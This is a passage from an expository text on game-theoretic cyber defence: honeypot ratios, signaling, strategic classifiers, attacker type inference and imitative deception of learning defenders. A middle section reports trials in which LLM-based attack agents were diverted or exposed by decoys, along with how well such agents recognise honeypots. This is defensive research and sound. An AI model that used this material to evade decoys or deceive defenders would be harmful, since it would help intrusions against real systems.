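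The kind of error the test makes also affects how honest the defender is. When wrong guesses about real machines and honeypots are equally bad for the attacker, this test leads the defender to tell the truth 75% of the time in the middle range of honeypot shares. A test that catches 70% of lies with 10% false alarms lowers that to 25%. The attacker knows this and interprets the labels accordingly, so a more honest defender doesn't necessarily give the attacker better information.

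The example's test, which has a 20% error rate of both kinds, is a special case in which a honeypot is equally likely to be attacked whichever label the defender gives it. The defender therefore has no reason to stop presenting everything as real.

### How many honeypots to use

A defender can simulate activity on a honeypot, but it can't easily make a working server look idle. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that a fixed share γ of real machines look busy and that the defender chooses only how its honeypots look.

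Let G be the attacker's net gain from a real machine and C its loss on a honeypot, each with one value for busy machines and another for quiet ones. The number of honeypots per real machine that makes both kinds unattractive is

γ G(busy)/C(busy) + (1 − γ) G(quiet)/C(quiet).

The share of honeypots in the whole network is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. If all machines look alike, the formula reduces to the opening example, where a ratio of 10/15 honeypots per real machine gives a share of 40%.

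The first term alone gives a lower threshold. If the defender has fewer honeypots than that, the honeypots all look busy and the attacker attacks every machine. Between the two thresholds, the attacker attacks all quiet machines and some busy ones. Above the higher threshold, the attacker attacks only some busy machines. Xu and colleagues prove that the best number of honeypots for the defender is always at one of the thresholds.

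In the simulation, the attacker gains 30 from a busy real machine and 10 from a quiet one, and loses 110 on a busy honeypot and 20 on a quiet one. If half of the real machines look busy, the higher threshold is 0.5 × 30/110 + 0.5 × 10/20 = 0.39 honeypots per real machine, a share of 27.9%. At that share, the defender's average payoff per real machine is about −17.9, compared with −30 without honeypots. Just below the threshold, the payoff falls to −26.1, so the simulation used a slightly higher share of 28.9%.

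Even then, the attacker attacks 80% of busy machines. This rate depends on the defender's payoffs, because simulating activity lowers the defender's payoff by 80 and an attack on a busy honeypot raises it by 100. If the attacker attacked fewer than 80% of busy machines, the defender would stop making honeypots look busy, and busy machines would become safe to attack again. If simulating activity lowered the defender's payoff by only 40, the attack rate would fall to 40%.

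Xu and colleagues also recommend switching to the lower threshold when more than 79% of real machines look busy, but this recommendation comes from an algebra error in one of the payoff formulas. With the correct formula, the higher threshold is better for every γ in this example. In their second simulation, 85% of real machines look busy and honeypots make up 17.8% of the network. The attacker attacks everything, and the defender gets −33.5. The higher threshold requires a honeypot share of about 23.5% and gives the defender −28.7.

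The paper also asks whether the two sides would find the equilibrium by learning. In fictitious play, each side assumes that the other uses a fixed mix of actions, estimates that mix from past frequencies, and plays a best response to it. The attacker in this model doesn't learn the type of each machine. It has to work out how honeypots behave from the share *P* of all machines that look busy:

share of honeypots that look busy = γ + (P − γ)/h.

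If half of the real machines look busy, and 28.9% of all machines are honeypots and 45.7% of all machines look busy, then about 35% of the honeypots must look busy. The defender counts how often the attacker attacks busy and quiet machines.

In the convergence proof, the defender has two options (busy or quiet honeypots) and the attacker has four (attack or withdraw after each signal). Fictitious play is known to converge in games where one side has only two options, except when there are certain ties, which the defender can avoid by moving slightly off the threshold. In the first simulation, behaviour settled near the equilibrium after about 10,000 of 100,000 rounds. Few human attackers would strike the same network that often, and the attacker also has to know both γ and the share of honeypots from the start.

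### Trials with people and AI agents

*Rouxii* (2026), a paper on AI attackers that recognise honeypots, summarises two experiments with people. In the Tularosa study, 130 professionals who test security by attacking systems tried to break into a network. Those who had merely heard that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably pick out the decoys. This supports the idea that an attacker's beliefs matter apart from the decoys. In the other experiment, deception lowered attackers' chance of identifying a true security risk by about 22% on average.

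Decoys can also divert AI agents. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. In the runs with decoys, it spent about 90% of its commands on them. This is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft, because even if they made no difference, both thefts would fall in the runs without decoys about 6% of the time.

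*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that added a second step. Before the attack, an AI model read each web application's source code and planned fake pages and passwords, at a median cost of $2.0 to $2.4 per application. When a visitor touched one of these or attacked a part of the application that the model had marked as risky, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies began using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The table shows how many of the real applications they broke into.

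| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's runs on the 40 tasks with decoys were missing or invalid. On 26 of its 60 tasks with this defence, ARTEX's attack succeeded against the copy, not the real application. The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. Roh and colleagues did not test whether simply blocking the identified attackers would have protected the real applications just as well, though it might have.

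The agents did not update their beliefs as the theory assumes. Across this defence and a more elaborate version, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those runs, it also reported another item as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both agents had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

Lures are less effective when the attacker has a real weakness to exploit. Roh and colleagues describe AgentTrap, a system that places traps beside the vulnerable page. It lowered attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys next to a page that leaked a real access key. A small AI model ignored the decoys, read the key and took the protected records in six requests.

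Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model to separate the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak in place. It stole nothing in the 20 sessions where the leak was removed, or in the 20 where a fake key replaced it. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than the repair did, but it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system then cut off the attacker's access.

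In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key chose the fake one and lost its access. This weakens the usual argument for honeypots, which is that honest users never touch them. A defender whose customers use AI agents should therefore treat contact with a decoy as strong evidence of an attack, but not as proof.

None of these AI trials tests the signaling game's main prediction, that enough honeypots deter attackers, because the agents had orders to attack and little to lose by touching a decoy. The trials do show that decoys can divert and expose an attacker that has already decided to attack.

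### Classifiers that applicants have to guess

The people a classifier judges may also be uncertain about it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), applicants for a job or loan have a prior over the classifiers the learner might be using. The learner has already fixed its classifier, but it can publish a list of candidates that must include the true one. Applicants rule out every classifier not on the list, then choose the change to their features that maximises their probability of acceptance minus the cost of the change.

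In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and applicants with at least 1.9 are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 for each point they add to their score. The learner accepts scores of 2 or more. If it publishes this threshold, everyone with a score above 1 moves up to 2, including the unqualified applicants between 1 and 1.9, and the learner classifies only 55% of applicants correctly.

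Now suppose applicants believe that the threshold is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%. Many unqualified applicants move up only to 1.8, because the extra distance of 0.2 to reach 2 outweighs the 0.1 it would add to their chance of acceptance. Applicants who start above 1.9 move to 2, since it is less than 0.1 away. The learner then classifies everyone correctly without publishing anything.

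In other cases the learner does best by revealing part of the truth. Suppose everyone with a score above 0 is qualified and the true threshold is 2/3. The applicants' prior puts probability one half on 2/3 and the other half on thresholds above 100, which almost no one can reach. An applicant who thinks the threshold is 2/3 with probability *r* will raise their score by up to *r* to meet it.

- If the learner publishes its threshold, *r* is 1, and unqualified applicants with scores above −1/3 get in.
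- If it says nothing, *r* is 1/2, and it rejects qualified applicants with scores below 1/6.
- If it publishes the true threshold along with false ones that had a total prior probability of 1/4, *r* is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and exactly the qualified applicants get in.

The false thresholds work like honeypots, because they lower the value of acting on the true one. Choosing the best list to publish is NP-hard for an arbitrary prior. If the prior gives *n* thresholds equal probability, an algorithm finds the best list in O(*n*³) time.

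For classifiers that accept scores above a threshold, Cohen and colleagues also prove that publishing the classifier minimises wrongful rejections, and that publishing nothing never leads to more wrongful acceptances than publishing it. There is therefore more reason to keep a spam filter secret than a lender's classifier, because honest senders rarely rewrite their mail to get past a filter and so gain little from knowing its rules. Secrecy can harm a lender, because qualified applicants then don't know what to change. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ghalme and colleagues that hiding a classifier can increase its error rate for this reason.

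### When attackers probe

A common objection to all these methods is that secrets don't last. In the example with thresholds of 1.8 and 2, everyone who moves up to 1.8 is rejected. If one of them tells others, the next applicants know that the threshold is 2, and the learner's accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. Cohen and colleagues' model covers a single round and assumes that applicants formed their prior from the classifier's past use, but past decisions would usually reveal more than the prior contains.

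Probing also weakens honeypots. If an attacker runs two independent tests, each wrong 20% of the time, the share of honeypots needed to deter all attacks rises from 73% to 91%. With three tests, it is 98%. Repeating the same test helps the attacker less, because it may make the same mistake each time. AI attackers may already be this good at recognising decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the attacker from *Rouxii* correctly identified 97% of freely available honeypot programs when its instructions included clues for spotting them, and 19% without the clues. If it were equally accurate at identifying real machines, a defender in the opening example would need about 96% honeypots.

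*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an AI agent can also use signs of deception during an attack to decide whether to keep attacking a machine, while a fixed script may continue even if the machine is a decoy.

An attacker has to interact with a machine to test it, and the defender can watch for that. In Roh and colleagues' trial, a handful of requests was usually enough to reveal ARTEX. (A defender who updates its beliefs about visitors this way is playing a different game, covered in the next section.) An attacker that avoids suspected honeypots will also avoid real machines that resemble them, so the defender can deter it by making real machines look like honeypots.

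The deterrence calculation for honeypots also requires less secrecy than the classifier example, because it assumes that the attacker knows what share of the machines are honeypots. The defender only has to hide which ones they are, and can restore that secrecy by replacing any honeypots that attackers find.

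## Inferring the attacker's type from behaviour, and attackers who disguise it

A prior over attacker types can start as a rough guess if the defender corrects it by observing the other player's behaviour. Liu, Comaniciu and Man modelled intrusion detection this way in *A Bayesian Game Approach for Intrusion Detection in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (2006). The defender doesn't know whether a network node is honest or malicious. The defender can monitor the node, but monitoring uses resources.

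A simplified version shows how the equilibrium depends on the prior. Suppose monitoring lowers the defender's payoff by 2 and stops any attack. An unmonitored attack raises the attacker's payoff by 10 and lowers the defender's by 10, while a monitored attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 5. Honest nodes never attack.

If malicious nodes always attack, monitoring is worthwhile only when the probability that the node is malicious is above 20%, so the defender never monitors below that threshold. Above it, both sides have to randomise, as in the two-message game. The defender monitors two thirds of the time, which leaves the attacker with an expected gain of zero. Malicious nodes attack just often enough to make the overall probability of an attack 20%.

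| Belief that the node is malicious | How often the defender monitors | How often a malicious node attacks | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | always | 1 |
| 40% | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 80% | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2 |

When the defender's suspicion is between 40% and 80%, increasing it changes the attacker's behaviour but not the defender's. This happens only if the attacker knows how suspicious the defender is.

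### Updating the belief

Suppose the defender watches a node over several rounds, starting with a 10% belief that it is malicious. In each round, a malicious node does something suspicious with probability 0.6 and an honest node with probability 0.1. A suspicious act is six times as likely to come from a malicious node, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the node is malicious by six. The first suspicious act raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a belief of 40%, and a second raises them to 36:9, or 80%.

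A quiet round multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, so two quiet rounds nearly cancel one suspicious act. If the node is malicious, the defender's belief that it is malicious still reaches 99% after about nine rounds on average. A defender who started at 1% instead of 10% would need about three more rounds, so a poor initial guess does limited harm if the two rates are right.

### Hiding among honest nodes

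The calculation assumes that malicious nodes don't change their behaviour to avoid suspicion. If a malicious node keeps to the honest rate of 0.1, the defender can't distinguish it from an honest node by its behaviour. But the node also gives up five of every six attacks, so watching for suspicious acts prevents damage even if the defender never identifies a malicious node.

If the defender expects every malicious node to act suspiciously in 60% of rounds, an attacker can avoid detection by keeping its rate below about 31%. The defender's belief then drifts towards "honest" in the long run, even if the node acts suspiciously three times as often as an honest one. The defender can fix this by adding a type with a rate of 30% to its list. If that type also starts with a probability of 10%, the defender needs about 44 rounds to become 99% sure that it is facing such an attacker, compared with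 nine rounds for one with a rate of 60%.

An attacker can also build up trust before it attacks. After 20 rounds with only two suspicious acts, the defender's belief that it faces an attacker is so low that it takes seven suspicious acts in a row to bring it back above 20%, whereas one was enough at the start. If the defender assumes that an honest node has a 1% chance of being taken over in each round, its belief never falls below 1%, and two suspicious acts in a row are enough.

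### Imitating another attacker

A defender who doesn't know an attacker's payoffs can try different levels of protection and see which target the attacker strikes. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, designed a method of this kind that needs no prior information. It relies on the attacker's responses being genuine, but some attackers can disguise their aims while still attacking.

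*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B, and nothing from a guarded target. An honest attacker prefers A until the defender guards it 75% of the time, so the defender learns to guard A that often and loses 0.25 on average when the attacker hits it.

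Suppose the attacker instead behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender then learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker still strikes A, gaining 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the defender loses 0.5. An attacker who really valued A at 1 could behave the same way, so the defender can't detect the lie. This is called imitative deception.

Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in security games an attacker free to imitate any type can always do best by leading the defender to play its worst-case strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing any attacks, so it gains nothing by learning from them. Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*.

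The proof relies on the fact that no lie can reduce the attacked target's protection below its worst-case level. The defender learns a commitment that makes all guarded targets equally attractive to the imagined attacker, and the attack falls on the one that is best for the defender. If that target had less protection than in the worst-case strategy, all other guarded targets would too, and the defender would have guards left over. An attacker can reach this limit by pretending to want only to cause damage, with a small adjustment if its favourite target is unguarded.

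In the earlier interval example, both targets are worth 5 to the attacker, and the defender loses 10 if target 1 is hit and 2 if target 2 is hit. An attacker who pretends to value the targets at 10 and 2 leads the defender to guard target 1 five sixths of the time. The attacker then strikes target 2, which raises its expected payoff from 2.50 to 4.17 and the defender's expected loss from 1 to 1.67.

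Outside security games, other lies can be better for the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower can compute its best false payoffs in polynomial time in any Stackelberg game with two payoff tables. Some lies also help the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to value cooperation. The leader then cooperates, and both do better than if the follower had been honest.

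### How much the defender loses

As long as the attacker keeps pretending to be another type, a defender in a security game gets at least its worst-case guarantee. The deception can therefore remove the whole benefit of knowing the attacker's payoffs, but do no further damage.

Simulations differ on how much of this benefit attackers take away. Gan, Xu and colleagues found that a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did almost as well as against an honest one, although the loss grew with the number of types. In their random games, lies that helped the leader partly offset those that hurt it. Nguyen and Xu found significant losses in security games, and the losses grew when attackers could misstate their payoffs by larger amounts or at more targets.

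How much the defender loses to deception depends largely on which types the attacker can imitate. Gan, Guo and colleagues found only small losses when they drew the list of types at random. The losses became large when they added one type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other types could imitate it. In security this type is hard to rule out, since some attackers want to cause as much damage as possible.

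One deceptive attacker can also distort what the defender learns about other attackers. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen et al., 2020) found that the defender still lost significantly when the deceptive attacker controlled only some of the attacks, like one poacher among several.

These results assume that the attacker never drops the disguise. Gan, Guo and colleagues justify this by arguing that a switch would alert the defender. But a single attack may do serious damage before the defender can respond. In the interval example, an attacker who pretends that target 1 is worth only 1 gets the defender to lower that target's coverage to one sixth. If the attacker then makes one surprise attack there, the defender loses 8.3 on average, five times its worst-case loss.

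### Making the lie unprofitable

The defender can deter imitation by changing how it responds to what it learns. In the example with targets A and B, suppose it guards A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time whenever it learns that both are worth 1. An imitator must then attack B to keep up the disguise, which gains it 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly.

This works if the attacker's only alternative is to pretend that A is worth 1. If it can also pretend that A is worth 1.1, it can gain about 1.43 by doing so. The defender therefore needs a policy, or menu, that specifies a commitment for every type it might learn, and the attacker has to know this policy.

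Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example with two conservation areas and two equally likely types of poacher. If type A imitates type B, the defender's average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0. A single commitment for both types, as in an ordinary Bayesian leader–follower game, also gives 0. With a menu that steers anyone behaving like type B to the area that type A values less, type A gains nothing by lying, and the defender gets 0.2475. (The paper gives type A's payoff from lying under this menu as −1, but its payoff table implies −1/3. The conclusion is the same.)

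In general Stackelberg games, finding the best menu is NP-hard, and so is finding a good approximation when there are many types. The problem becomes a linear program if the defender may choose among outcomes at random and must make honesty optimal for every type. Random menus can also give the defender a much higher payoff. In one example with three poacher types, they raise it from at most 1/3 to 2/3, because an imitator can no longer be sure of being steered to its favourite area.

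Gan, Guo and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for security games with a finite list of attacker types. It maximises the smallest ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would have got from an honest attacker. They use a ratio because no policy can beat the worst-case strategy against an attacker who truly wants only damage, so comparing policies by their lowest payoff wouldn't separate the good from the bad.

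They also propose a simpler rule for an unknown list. When several targets are equally attractive to the learned type, the defender steers the attack to one at random, favouring those where the defender loses less. In simulations that included the directly opposed type, this rule usually did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best menu. It doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. In the example with A and B, it lowers the liar's payoff from 1.5 to 1, still more than the honest payoff of 0.75.

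### Learning how common each type is

If many different attackers appear over time, the defender can estimate the prior over attacker types from how often each type appears. It also needs a model of how each attacker chooses a target. De Nittis and Trovò describe a model that weighs a target's protection, gain and penalty, with weights fitted to people's choices in experiments. They report that the fitted weight on protection was positive, which would mean people preferred well-guarded targets, although the participants mostly chose targets with moderate or low protection. A model that allowed people to misjudge probabilities corrected this error, which more data would not have fixed in the original model.

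Learning the type frequencies is easier when the attacker payoffs are known. In the earlier two-target example with types A and B, the best commitment is to guard target 1 either half or two thirds of the time. Guarding it half the time gives the defender 0.5, and guarding it two thirds of the time gives the defender the share of type A minus 1/3. The defender therefore only needs to know whether type A makes up more than 5/6 of attackers.

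If the true share is 84%, the defender needs roughly 3,000 attacks before the typical error in its estimate is as small as the distance to 5/6. But the defender loses only about 0.007 per round by choosing wrongly, or 20 over 3,000 rounds. Smaller differences take longer to detect but also lose the defender less per round, which is why total regret against the best fixed commitment can grow only in proportion to √T over *T* rounds.

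Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, studied defenders who face a sequence of attackers from a known list of *K* types. The types may arrive in any order, including the one that makes learning hardest. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, describe the regret in this line of work as √T times a polynomial in *K*. (The online method for detection thresholds described earlier has a similar √T bound.)

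Personnat and colleagues assume instead that types are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. They divide the possible commitments into regions where each type's response stays the same, so the leader's expected payoff can jump only at the borders. Their analysis also covers several followers at once. With one follower per round and *m* leader actions, the bounds are as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

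| Results | Known in advance | Seen after each round | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnat and colleagues | every type's payoffs | type | √(min{m, K} · T) |
| Personnat and colleagues | every type's payoffs | action only | at most K√T |
| Bollini and colleagues | no follower payoffs | type | K²√T, plus a term that grows more slowly |
| Bollini and colleagues | no follower payoffs | action only | can grow in proportion to T for about 2²ᵇ rounds |

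In the last row, *b* is the number of bits needed to store a payoff. The third row treats *m* as fixed, because regret can otherwise grow exponentially with the number of leader actions. Personnat and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the regret bound in the first row by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

### What the defender must observe

A defender who sees only actions may have to give up payoff to keep learning. In the two-target example, both types attack target 1 when the defender guards it half the time, so the defender can't learn from their attacks how common each type is. When the defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time, type B attacks target 2 instead. A defender unsure of the frequencies therefore has to use the two-thirds rate some of the time to learn them, even if one half turns out to be better.

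If the defender doesn't know the payoffs either, seeing only the attacker's actions isn't enough. Bollini and colleagues prove this with games in which all attacker types take the action the defender wants only within one tiny region of commitments. Outside that region, the defender always sees the same responses, which don't show where the region is. With 32-bit payoffs, the search could take on the order of 2⁶⁴ rounds (about 18 quintillion).

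When the leader also sees types, their method works in stages:

1. It estimates how common the types are and sets aside the rarest ones.
2. For each remaining type, it finds the borders at which that type changes its response. It repeats a commitment until the type appears, which is why very rare types would take too long.
3. It drops commitments that are clearly worse than the best, then repeats the process with half the permitted error.

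The defender can put off dealing with rare types because they have little effect on the average payoff. That reasoning requires losses to have a known limit, and it doesn't protect a defender who could be ruined by a single rare attack. The defender must also be able to observe attackers' types, which is a strong requirement, as it was for the online detection thresholds.

### Attackers who plan ahead

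All the regret bounds above assume that each attacker chooses its best response to the current commitment and ignores later rounds. Personnat and colleagues state this explicitly. De Nittis and Trovò describe a result in which the defender learns attackers' preferences from their responses to only three defender strategies, and it also assumes that attackers don't adapt. The assumption is reasonable if each attacker appears once, because a poacher who will never return gains nothing by misleading the defender. It is much less reasonable for a criminal group that attacks the same bank every week.

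A deceived defender can still have low regret. In the example with targets A and B, a defender that learns the false payoffs has no regret, because guarding each target half the time is optimal against the behaviour it sees. However, it loses twice as much as it would against an honest attacker.

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes earlier work that explains such lies as far-sighted play in a repeated game, where the attacker accepts a worse result now to get a better commitment later. The defender can weaken this incentive by waiting to use what it learns. Suppose the attacker values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. If the defender waits *D* rounds, the future benefit of a lie is at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible gain in one round.

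With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this limit is about 5% of the largest gain. The attacker's responses will be close to its true best responses, and a commitment that allows for small errors, such as Gan and colleagues' robust equilibrium from 2023, can tolerate the remaining deviations. For a much more patient attacker, with γ = 0.99, the same limit requires a delay of about 750 rounds. That delay would also slow the defender's response to attackers who aren't lying.
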